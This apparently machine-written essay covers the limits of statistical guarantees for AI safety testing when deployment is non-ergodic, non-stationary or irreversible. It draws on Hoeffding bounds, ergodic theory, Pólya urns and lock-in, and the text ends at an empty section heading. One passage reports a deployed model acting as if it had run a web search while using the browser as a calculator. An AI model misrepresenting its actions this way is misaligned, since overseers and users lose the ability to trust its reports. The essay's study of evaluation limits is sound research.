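# Non-ergodic deployment environments and the limits of learning aligned behavior from past data

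## What a training guarantee promises and what it assumes

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents learn their behavior from past data. A developer gathers text, examples and human judgments, adjusts a model until its outputs fit them, tests the result on cases kept out of training, and releases it. Alignment is the part of this work concerned with whether the system does what its developers and users intend without causing harm. Statistics gives a good reason to trust this procedure, because under certain conditions a model that does well on a sample will do about as well on the population it was drawn from.

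Deployment can break those conditions. The circumstances that produced the training data may never recur, the model may change the world it is deployed in, and some mistakes there are permanent. A process is non-ergodic when the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories, and a deployed system has only one history. How much of a statistical guarantee still holds in such a world depends on what exactly it guaranteed.

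### From past data to a policy

One system can learn from several forms of data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models. The models learn from documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants the model to have) and from fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They also learn from transcripts that demonstrate a good answer, for example to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses and the training process makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score can come from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer.

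Even a written principle, which covers cases that nobody has listed, has to reach the model through a finite amount of training text. To make their advice transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues cut the constitution into sections, had Claude write a dilemma and a reply, and then had it rewrite the reply with the relevant section in view.

OpenAI keeps a comparable document, the Model Spec, as a target for training and testing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the model can differ from the document, since no training process covers every context and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, with the aim of having models use good judgment in situations their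 instructions do not address.

Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns to every situation an action or a set of probabilities over actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A policy yields a reply to every possible conversation, including those unlike anything in the training data, so developers test it on cases it has not trained on. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study covering about 1.3 million real conversations. They cut past conversations off after a user's message, had the model awaiting release write the next reply, and counted the bad replies with an automated grader.

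### The guarantee for independent draws

Write $P$ for the probability distribution that generates the training and test cases, and $Q$ for the distribution of cases the model meets in use. Let $\pi$ be the policy and $\ell(\pi,x)$ its loss on case $x$, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the loss is 1 if the reply violates the developer's rules and 0 if it doesn't. The risk of the policy under $P$ is its average loss over everything $P$ could produce:

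$$R_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(\pi,x)]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all of $P$. A tester has $n$ cases, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the average loss on them, which is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R_n(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\pi,x_i)$$

In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how far apart the two can be. If the $n$ cases are independent draws from $P$, and the developer settled on $\pi$ before anyone drew them, then for any margin $t>0$

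$$\Pr\big(R_P(\pi)-\hat R_n(\pi)\ge t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

The left side is the chance of an unlucky sample, one that makes the policy look better than it is by $t$ or more. That chance shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. It is often handier to pick the chance of error one can tolerate, call it $\delta$, and solve for the margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(\pi)\le \hat R_n(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

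For 10,000 test cases and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The theorem holds for any $P$, and applying it requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings or number of parameters.

Developers hold out test cases because the policy must be chosen before the draws. If a developer tries a thousand versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on one shared test, the margin has to cover all thousand at once. The standard correction replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(1000/\delta)$, which increases the margin to about 2.2 points, a tolerable amount. If the developer trains on the test cases themselves, the inequality doesn't apply.

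### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 independent test conversations and finds no violations at all. Hoeffding's inequality puts the violation rate below 1.2%, but it has to work for every kind of loss, and for a count of zero a direct calculation does much better. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent conversations all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is a rate the tester can rule out with 95% confidence. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

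$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers have long used it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless. For 10,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. A rate at that bound would produce about 300 violations over a million deployment conversations.

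The true rate might be much lower, but a clean test is weak evidence about how much lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a model that violates its rules once in 10,000 conversations still has a 36.8% chance of completing a 10,000-conversation test without a violation. That model would commit about 100 violations in a million conversations. A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would complete a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure only 0.5% of the time.

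Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Because of this difference in scale, testing can miss a failure that later appears in use, even if the test cases were a perfectly fair sample.

The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognizes a violation on sight and cares only about the total rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next output contains a type of failure nobody has yet seen. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds despite the repeated checks: with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is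 fixed in advance, the chance of an unseen failure type at the moment of stopping is below $\varepsilon$. This is about as strong as pre-deployment guarantees currently get, but in its basic form it still assumes independent draws from a fixed deployment distribution, so that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. An extension allows tests on a different mix of tasks, provided the developer knows how that mix differs from the one in deployment.

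### Four assumptions behind the number

If 10,000 test conversations contain no violations, we can infer that the next million will probably contain no more than about 300, but only by making four assumptions. The test results cannot establish any of them.

The most familiar assumption is that deployment cases come from $P$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a machine learning textbook chapter, describes a startup that developed a blood test for a disease of older men and used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, for reasons that had little to do with the disease. Kaur shows that the bound depends completely on this assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs in some set $A$, which has almost no probability under $P$ and nearly all of it under $Q$. The model passes the test but misbehaves in nearly every deployment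 conversation. A clean test therefore puts no limit on risk under $Q$ without a further assumption that links the two distributions.

Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmark prompts imitate attacks, and they may resemble real attacks more than everyday chat. For agents, which act through tools instead of just answering, test prompts can differ in kind from what they meet in use. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) contrast a typical test item, a few sentences of scenario with a couple of answers to choose from, with the stream of emails, chat messages and files that an office agent would have to make sense of before noticing there was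 a decision to make.

A second assumption is that the recorded history is representative. In an example from the same textbook chapter, a shop's recommendation system works well all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. The developer sampled the right shop and the right customers, but from only one stretch of time. Similarly, ten thousand conversations from the same two weeks are a sample of only one two-week period.

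A milder problem arises whenever groups of test cases are related. Kaur works through the case of prompts written from templates, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. Each prompt then provides less than a third as much information as an independent one, so 10,000 clean conversations count as roughly 2,900, and the 300 possible violations per million become about 1,000. Kaur notes that this calculation is approximate, but the correlation certainly raises the number of possible violations. More data would fix both this problem and the one with the Santa hats. But some processes are non-ergodic, and for these no amount of data from a single history would be enough.

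The calculation also assumes that the world does not react to the model. It treats the coming million conversations as already fixed, whichever model the developer releases. Suppose a bank finds that loan applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and starts to lend accordingly. Before long every applicant is wearing Oxfords, and nobody has become any more creditworthy. The bank's past data were accurate, and its test on held-out applicants would have been accurate too, but shoes stopped predicting repayment once the bank used them to decide who got loans.

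Finally, the guarantee assumes that errors average out, so that their rate is what matters. Some losses don't average out. A family whose house burns down does not get it back by going the next thirty years without a fire. A rate of 300 per million may be a sensible way to describe the damage from rude replies or wrong dates. For failures where one is too many, the relevant number is the chance of at least one. A rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over a million conversations. To show with the same 95% confidence as before that this chance is at most 5%, a tester would need about 58 million test conversations without a violation. Even then, the test covers only the model's outputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that harm depends on what an output leads to in its surroundings, and a tester who grades replies doesn't observe that.

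### Lacking a guarantee is different from failing

When an assumption fails, three claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that no guarantee exists, that the model will fail, and that nothing about the new situation can be learned from past data.

If no guarantee exists, the tester cannot prove that the risk is low, because at least one deployment distribution compatible with what the tester knows has a high risk. Kaur's argument using the set $A$ is of this type. It shows that a disaster is consistent with a clean test, but leaves open whether any real user ever sends an input from $A$.

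A prediction that the model will fail is about the actual $Q$. The OpenAI forecasts were also made without a guarantee. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that new tools, world events and the seasons all change what people type, so each forecast is conditional on the traffic they sampled. Yet across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehavior, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. I would not call this a major success for simulation, because for the newest model, assuming no change from its predecessor worked about as well overall.

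One forecast also missed badly. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, against a predicted 1.7. The researchers trace most of that error to differences between their test setup and the live product, which they think engineering can fix. Still, the practical drawback of lacking a guarantee is that nobody had a theorem to identify the bad forecast in advance.

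The claim that nothing can be learned is the strongest of the three, and it is true only in an extreme case. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example: if every animal people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and the pictures stay the same, no number of old pictures will reveal the switch. Without any assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ relate, learning a reliable classifier is therefore impossible. With modest assumptions, such as that the mix of pictures changes while the labels keep their meaning, some algorithms can detect the change and partly correct for it. Old data can be useful even without correction. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, held with much older models, the typical error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

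The opposite confusion is also possible, because a guarantee can hold in full while the model fails 300 times in a million. The discussion below drops the four assumptions one at a time, starting with the assumption that one recorded history can represent all the others.

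## Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves by averaging violations across many separate conversations, each from a fresh start, or over one long deployment. Testing before release mostly gives the first kind of average, but people affected by the deployed system experience the second. Anyone who treats one recorded history as representative assumes that the two averages agree.

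Ergodic theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a process's average over time equals its average over all possible states. It grew out of nineteenth-century physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to replace the average over a gas's long motion, which nobody could observe, with an average over all the states the gas could be in.

### Ensemble averages and time averages

Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be a random process, for example the conversations a deployed model has, in order. Let $f(X_t)$ be some number computed from each one, such as the loss. Now imagine many parallel copies of the world and label them $i$. The ensemble average fixes a moment $t$ and averages over the copies. The time average stays in one copy and averages over its history:

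$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(X_t^{(i)}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f\big(X_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected total reward, which is an ensemble average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the ensemble average differs from the time average, expected reward can be a poor guide to what a single agent will experience.

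A process is stationary if its statistical law does not change over time, so that any pattern of outcomes is as likely to begin today as a year from now. The outcomes can vary and depend on one another. For example, rainy days tend to come in runs, but the weather would still be stationary in a climate with no seasons and no long-term change.

In 1931 George David Birkhoff proved that in a stationary process the time average of any quantity with a finite mean settles down to a limit, in all histories except a set with probability zero. If the process is also ergodic, that limit is the ensemble average:

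$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(X_t)=\mathbb{E}[f(X_1)]\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Formally, a stationary process is ergodic if every event whose truth does not depend on when one starts watching has probability zero or one. An example of such an event is "the long-run violation rate is above 1%". Any two histories of an ergodic process therefore agree, with probability one, on whether a given event of this kind occurs.

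Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, Birkhoff's theorem does not require the cases to be independent. However, it describes only the limit, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so it does not provide the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 cases.

### A coin drawn once from a bag

A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws one at random and tosses it forever. To an observer who doesn't know which coin it is, the chance of heads is 0.5 on the first toss and on the millionth, and the chance of any pattern of tosses is the same whenever it starts. The process is therefore stationary. But it isn't ergodic, because the long-run share of heads is 0.2 in half of the histories and 0.8 in the other half, rather than 0.5 in all of them.

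Every stationary process has this structure, under mild technical conditions. The ergodic decomposition theorem states that the law $\mu$ of whole histories is a mixture of ergodic laws $\mu_\theta$,

$$\mu=\int \mu_\theta\,dw(\theta)$$

where the weights $w$ give the probability of each component. Each history follows one component from beginning to end, and its time averages converge to that component's means. For the bag, the mixture is simply $\tfrac12\mu_{0.2}+\tfrac12\mu_{0.8}$.

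An observer can learn quickly which coin is in play. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After ten tosses with eight heads, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in its favor. Even a majority vote over 11 tosses picks the right coin 98.8% of the time. From then on, the observer can forecast the long-run share of heads about as well as if the process had been ergodic.

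Tossing one coin doesn't reveal what the other coins in the bag are like. For 10,000 independent draws, Hoeffding's margin was 1.2 percentage points, but the average of 10,000 tosses of this coin will miss the bag's average of 0.5 by about 30 points, whichever coin it is. Any two tosses have a correlation of 0.36 because they share the same unknown coin. As a result, the 10,000 tosses estimate the bag's average less precisely than three tosses that each use a freshly drawn coin. Only drawing more coins would improve the estimate. A tester using Kaur's templated prompts could do the equivalent by adding more templates, but a single history contains only one coin.

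In practice the boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Suppose that after each toss there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone swaps the coin for the other one. The process is now ergodic, with a long-run average of 0.5 in every history. Yet a run of 10,000 tosses has a 99% chance of containing no swap, and such a run looks just like one from the original process. A finite record therefore cannot show that a process is ergodic. For a deployed system, it matters more whether conditions will vary over their full range within the relevant years, and judging that requires knowledge of how the world works as well as data.

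### A Pólya urn as a recommender

In the bag example, chance fixes the long-run average before the first toss. In an urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya, the draws gradually determine it. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same color, and we repeat this forever.

The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two-thirds or one-third. By the time the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share settles at a value that varies from one history to the next.

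The order of the colors turns out not to matter. Red, red, blue has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, and blue, red, red has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac24=\tfrac1{12}$. In general, any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so

$$\Pr(k\text{ red draws out of }n)=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

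Every count from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. In the limit, the red share is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.

The balls can also stand for clicks. A site has two equally good videos and starts each one with one click. It shows each visitor one video, chosen with probability proportional to its past clicks, and the visitor always clicks on it. There is a one in five chance that one video ends up with more than 90% of the clicks.

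Someone inside one of these worlds can forecast its future well. If the red video has 700 of the first 1,000 clicks, there is a 95% probability that its long-run share will be within three percentage points of 70%. But those clicks give no information about a second world that starts from scratch. The red video's long-run share there is still uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%, so a 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, and the blue video is as likely as the red one to lead.

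The click record also doesn't show why red is ahead. Because the order of the draws doesn't affect a sequence's probability, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti applies: the urn's draws have exactly the same distribution as tosses of one coin picked at random from a bag with a coin for every heads rate between 0 and 1. The draws are therefore stationary and non-ergodic. No analysis of one sequence of clicks can distinguish a public with a fixed 70% taste for red from a public with no preference and a site that amplified early luck. A log of what the site displayed would help, because visitors with no preference would click on either video whenever it appeared. Observing a second world or resetting the counts would also help. Retraining a model on such clicks adds another feedback loop.

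### Non-ergodic, non-stationary and irreversible

People often use these three words for the same vague worry about an unpredictable future, but they name different properties.

| Process | Does its law stay the same? | Do all histories share one long-run average? | Can earlier states return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin drawn once from a bag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sales in a shop with regular seasons | No | Yes | Yes |
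| A light bulb that nobody replaces | No | Yes, because every bulb ends up dark | No |
| The contents of a Pólya urn | No | No | No |

The coin is non-ergodic, the shop is non-stationary, and the bulb is irreversible. The bulb is also non-stationary. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, a stationary process that starts in a condition with positive probability will almost surely return to it again and again, so a process with permanent loss cannot be stationary. A process can be non-stationary without permanent loss, as the shop is, because December returns every year.

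Birkhoff's theorem covers only stationary processes, so the third column uses a looser test for non-stationary ones. Baumann and colleagues distinguish strict ergodicity, in which the two averages agree at every time step, from asymptotic ergodicity, in which they agree in the long run. The bulb passes the asymptotic test but fails the strict one, because most new bulbs are lit while the time average of light is zero.

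They also list ways ergodicity can break down for a learning agent. Its rewards may depend on earlier rewards, as when it repeatedly bets a share of its wealth. The rules of its environment may change, or the environment may appear to change because other agents are learning at the same time. The environment may also contain regions with no path between them, so the agent's long-run average depends on which region it ends up in.

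### Lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets that divide into separate histories in this way. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) set out the mechanism in a simple model. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best.

Buyers arrive one at a time, and each permanently adopts technology A or technology B. Half of them, the R-buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, prefer B. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already adopted each technology, an R-buyer gets $a_R+r\,n_A$ from A and $b_R+r\,n_B$ from B. With $r>0$, each technology becomes more valuable as it spreads, a condition that economists call increasing returns. An R-buyer abandons A once B is far enough ahead:

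$$n_B-n_A>\frac{a_R-b_R}{r}$$

A similar threshold applies to S-buyers. While the lead stays between the two thresholds, it follows a random walk, rising or falling by one depending on which type of buyer arrives next. Once it crosses either threshold, both types buy the leading technology and the lead can only grow. The random walk eventually crosses one of the thresholds with probability 1, so a single technology always takes over the market.

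Suppose each type of buyer values its favorite technology at 10 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one unit to its value. The market then locks in when one technology gets 11 buyers ahead, which happens after 121 buyers on average, and each technology wins in half the histories. If R-buyers value A at 20 units more than B, A wins in about two-thirds of histories. B still takes the whole market in the remaining third, even though the stronger preference is for A.

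Other kinds of returns give the opposite result. If the value of a technology doesn't depend on how many people use it, the lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the number of buyers, so market shares approach fifty-fifty. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when growing demand for hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites, buyers switch to whichever option is behind and the shares again approach fifty-fifty. Arthur calls these markets ergodic because different sequences of small events lead to the same shares. By "small events" he means whatever the observer doesn't know, in this case the order in which buyers arrive, so an observer who knew the order could predict the winner.

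Lock-in also limits what a later correction can achieve. A small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect once the gap has opened, and a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the winner. Arthur suggests the gasoline car as a historical example. It gained its edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system could have matched the conventional car on weight and fuel cost.

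According to Page, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* changed the prevailing belief that markets choose the best technology into a belief that they do so only under some conditions. Critics accept that history can matter but doubt that markets often stay stuck with an inferior option that somebody could profitably replace. That dispute is about efficiency, and a process can be non-ergodic without being inefficient. For example, driving on the left is no worse than driving on the right, but a country that has settled on one side will not drift to the other.

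### The same songs in eight worlds

Each market's history happens only once, so nobody can check whether gasoline would win again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a market they could run several times. Visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. The two experiments ran between October 2004 and March 2005 with 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

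In each experiment the researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The songs appeared in random positions in the first experiment. In the second, the page sorted them by downloads, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

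The researchers measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. Two groups of 700 will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers made the same comparison between random halves of the independent group 1,000 times. In both experiments, the shares differed more between worlds than between halves, and the result was statistically significant. The difference between worlds was larger when the page sorted songs by popularity. Watts later wrote, in a passage quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another.

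Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and on average better songs did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A chart from one of these worlds therefore reflects both quality, which is fixed like the coin's rate, and accumulated luck, as in the urn. The researchers could separate the two influences because they had eight worlds and an independent group. A model trained to predict downloads in one world would learn that world's accidents along with its listeners' judgments of quality, and predictions based on either would score as correct on held-out downloads from the same world.

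Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each, because women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this had much effect. Ergodicity also concerns what happens in the limit, which can't be established from 700 visitors. But the measured unpredictability had roughly leveled off by the end, so the differences probably weren't about to vanish. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

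### What economists mean by a non-ergodic economy

Some economists have called the whole economy non-ergodic, usually in a different sense. *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (Davidson, 1991) argues that in many important situations people face "true" uncertainty about the consequences of their choices, which statistics of past data cannot remove. In a 1996 passage reproduced in the blog post *Davidson on “Reality and Economic Theory”* (2013), Davidson traced the mainstream's confidence to an assumption of ergodicity. Forecasters would need a sample from the future but can't have one, so they assume that a sample from the past is just as good. *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* (Olesen, 2016) describes the rejection of this assumption as one of three breaks with classical economics that Davidson attributed to Keynes.

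The Nobel laureate Douglass North used "ergodic" in a similar sense. In *Dealing with a Non-Ergodic World* (1999), he defined an ergodic world as one with a stable underlying structure, so that a theory can be applied repeatedly. He argued that the world is continually new on most issues that matter. He distinguished this novelty from ordinary ignorance, which more knowledge can turn into calculable risk. North allowed that some aspects of the world may be ergodic and that history holds some lessons, but he urged care in drawing them.

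The bag of coins would count as ergodic under North's definition, since nothing about it ever changes, but it is a standard example of a non-ergodic process under the mathematical one. It is also a counterexample to the claim that non-ergodic processes have unknowable futures, because a few dozen tosses of a coin are enough to forecast its later tosses. *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016) raises a related objection to Davidson, using a simple model of ergodicity that lacks many of the properties his approach ascribes to ergodicity.

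The objection does not refute the economists' main claim. Economies may well change in ways that cannot be predicted from past data, and if they do, forecasts from those data will fail. But this is a claim about novelty, so it needs evidence that the law governing the process itself changes unpredictably. Evidence that histories diverge is not enough. Nor is evidence of change in general, because some changes are predictable, as when a shopkeeper uses several years of records to forecast December sales. The more recent argument that non-ergodicity makes general AI impossible has the same gap.

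## What can be learned from a single history

A deployed system only has to deal with the history it is in. Someone who has tossed one coin from the bag 10,000 times knows nothing about the other coin, but that doesn't matter if the next 10,000 tosses use the same coin. Several theorems make this idea precise. How much they guarantee depends on which error has to become small and what the learner may assume about the process that generates the data.

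### Judging a learner by its own history

A guarantee normally compares a model's average loss on a sample with its expected loss under the whole law of the process. If the process is non-ergodic, that law is a mixture, and one history reveals only one component of it. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, propose a different target: the model's long-run average loss along the same history that supplied the training data. They see no reason to care about an average over systems that the learner will never encounter. Formally, they ask for

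$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}f(X_t)-\mathbb{E}[f\mid\mathcal I]\Big|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta$$

where $\mathcal F$ contains the loss functions of all the candidate models and $\mathcal I$ records which ergodic component the history belongs to. The inequality limits the chance that any candidate's average loss on the sample is $\varepsilon$ or more away from its long-run average in that history.

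Suppose that, in every component, the probability of a misleading sample is at most $\delta$ after $n$ observations. The same bound then holds for the mixture, because its probability of a misleading sample is the average of the components' probabilities. Non-ergodicity therefore does not increase the amount of data required. After 10,000 tosses of a coin drawn from a bag, Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 percentage points applies to that coin, whatever other coins were in the bag.

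A learner can sometimes discover more from a single history than which ergodic component it belongs to. Suppose a fair coin decides the first symbol of a sequence that then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This process is ergodic, since every history averages one half, yet a learner who sees one symbol can predict all the rest. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) proves that the learnable properties of a stationary process can go beyond the ergodic decomposition in this way.

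Shalizi and Kontorovich's result assumes that some $n$ is sufficient for all the components, and ergodicity alone does little to justify that assumption. Takahashi (2011), in *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes*, notes that no rate of convergence holds for all ergodic processes. He also proves that there is an ergodic process on which every computer program that itself determines when it has enough data will fail. If such a program is used to estimate the frequency of every pattern at every level of accuracy, then with probability one it will, in at least one case, either give no estimate or give one that is too far off.

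Bounds for finite samples therefore need an assumption about how fast the process's dependence on its past fades, a property called mixing. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) uses a mild version, which assumes that information from $d$ or more steps ago can lower a model's expected loss below its average by at most $\phi_d$, a number that shrinks as $d$ grows. Observations $d$ steps apart then behave almost like independent draws. If the dependence fades within about 100 steps, 10,000 observations give roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and Hoeffding's margin widens from 1.2 points to about 12.

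It is hard to establish whether a real process mixes this fast. Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet remarked in *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (1997) that there was essentially no method for testing it. The bag of coins shows one reason for caution. Tosses of any one coin are independent, but in the mixture the first few tosses remain informative about all later ones, even the millionth.

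### Small errors on average and at every step

In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked what a forecaster could achieve without any assumption about mixing. A stationary process produces a sequence of zeros and ones. Let $p_t$ be the true probability, given everything so far, that the next symbol is a 1, and let $\hat p_t$ be the forecast. The forecaster doesn't have to foresee the symbol itself. For a fair coin, a forecast of one half is perfect. There are two natural ways to ask for forecasts that become accurate:

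$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat p_t-p_t|\to 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad|\hat p_t-p_t|\to 0$$

One standard for a forecasting method is that its average error shrinks to zero, which allows occasional large errors if they become rare enough. A stricter standard is that large errors eventually stop. A single method can meet the first standard for every stationary process, ergodic or not, but no single method can meet the stricter one even for every stationary ergodic process.

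Several people proved versions of the positive result. In 1978 Donald Ornstein showed how to estimate the probability of one fixed next symbol by using more and more of the past before it. In 1988 Boris Ryabko built a predictor whose average error along the sequence goes to zero, and in 1992 Paul Algoet extended Ornstein's result to much more general kinds of outcome. The method of Morvai and colleagues is the easiest to describe. It takes the last $\ell$ symbols and searches backward for the $J$ most recent earlier occurrences of the same string. Its forecast for the next symbol is the share of those occurrences that were followed by a 1. Both $\ell$ and $J$ increase as the record lengthens, slowly enough that the search seldom runs out of data.

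This works for any stationary process because strings with positive probability keep recurring, by Poincaré's theorem, and the frequencies of what follows them converge, by Birkhoff's. Longer strings capture more of the past's information about what comes next. The frequencies in this history don't have to match those in another. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) conclude in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* that "ergodicity itself is not a vital assumption for prediction."

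Morvai and colleagues also show that when decisions are based on these forecasts, the average loss per decision approaches the lowest long-run average that anyone could reach, even someone who knew the true probabilities given the infinite past. But convergence can be very slow. For the methods with the strongest form of convergence, the amount of past data needed to collect $k$ matching samples can grow like a tower of exponentials, $C^{C^{C^{\cdots}}}$, whose height increases with $k$. As far as Morvai and colleagues knew, nobody had applied one of these methods to any data, even simulated data, by 1997. Their own method needs far less data, but they consider it hopeless to look for a bound on the speed of convergence without prior knowledge that narrows down the possible processes.

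### Why a forecaster can always be surprised

David Bailey proved the negative result in an unpublished 1976 thesis, and Boris Ryabko found it independently. Györfi and colleagues later gave a proof short enough to sketch here.

A climber moves on an infinite ladder. From rung 0 the climber always goes to rung 1 and then rung 2. From rung 2 onward, a fair coin decides whether each move is one rung up or back to 0. The climber's position is a stationary and ergodic process if the starting rung has the right distribution. The forecaster sees only the label of the current rung, which is 0 or 1. Rungs 0 and 1 have the label 0, and every even rung from 2 upward has the label 1. An adversary who knows the forecasting method chooses the labels of the odd rungs from 3 upward.

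When the climber first reaches rung $2k$, the forecaster can work out the climber's position from the labels but has never seen the label of rung $2k+1$. If that label is 0, the next symbol is certain to be 0, because a fall to the bottom also produces a 0. If the label is 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2. The true probability of a 1 is therefore either 0 or 1/2, and the past contains no information about which. A forecast of at least 1/4 is wrong by at least 1/4 if the label is 0, and a forecast below 1/4 is wrong by more than 1/4 if the label is 1. The forecast may vary with the path the climber took, so the adversary picks the label that causes this error in the more likely of the two cases. This makes the forecast wrong by at least 1/4, with probability at least 1/8, at every new height. Hence, with probability at least 1/8, errors of this size never stop.

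The bad forecasts do become rare. The climber takes about a million steps on average to reach rung 20 for the first time, and only ten of those steps are first arrivals at even rungs. Ten bad forecasts in a million hardly affect the average error, so a process that makes the forecaster fail at individual steps is harmless when forecasts are judged by their average error.

The proof shows that for every forecaster there is a process that it forecasts poorly. However, someone who happened to know the labels would forecast any process in the construction perfectly. The theorem therefore rules out a universal method but leaves open whether a particular method suits a particular process.

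For deployed systems, the ladder illustrates the limits of a good average. The surprises occur exactly when the process enters a situation it has not been in before, and there is always another such situation to come. The average is the right measure if errors in new situations do about as much harm as errors elsewhere, but not if a single error can be permanent.

### When no stationary model is exactly right

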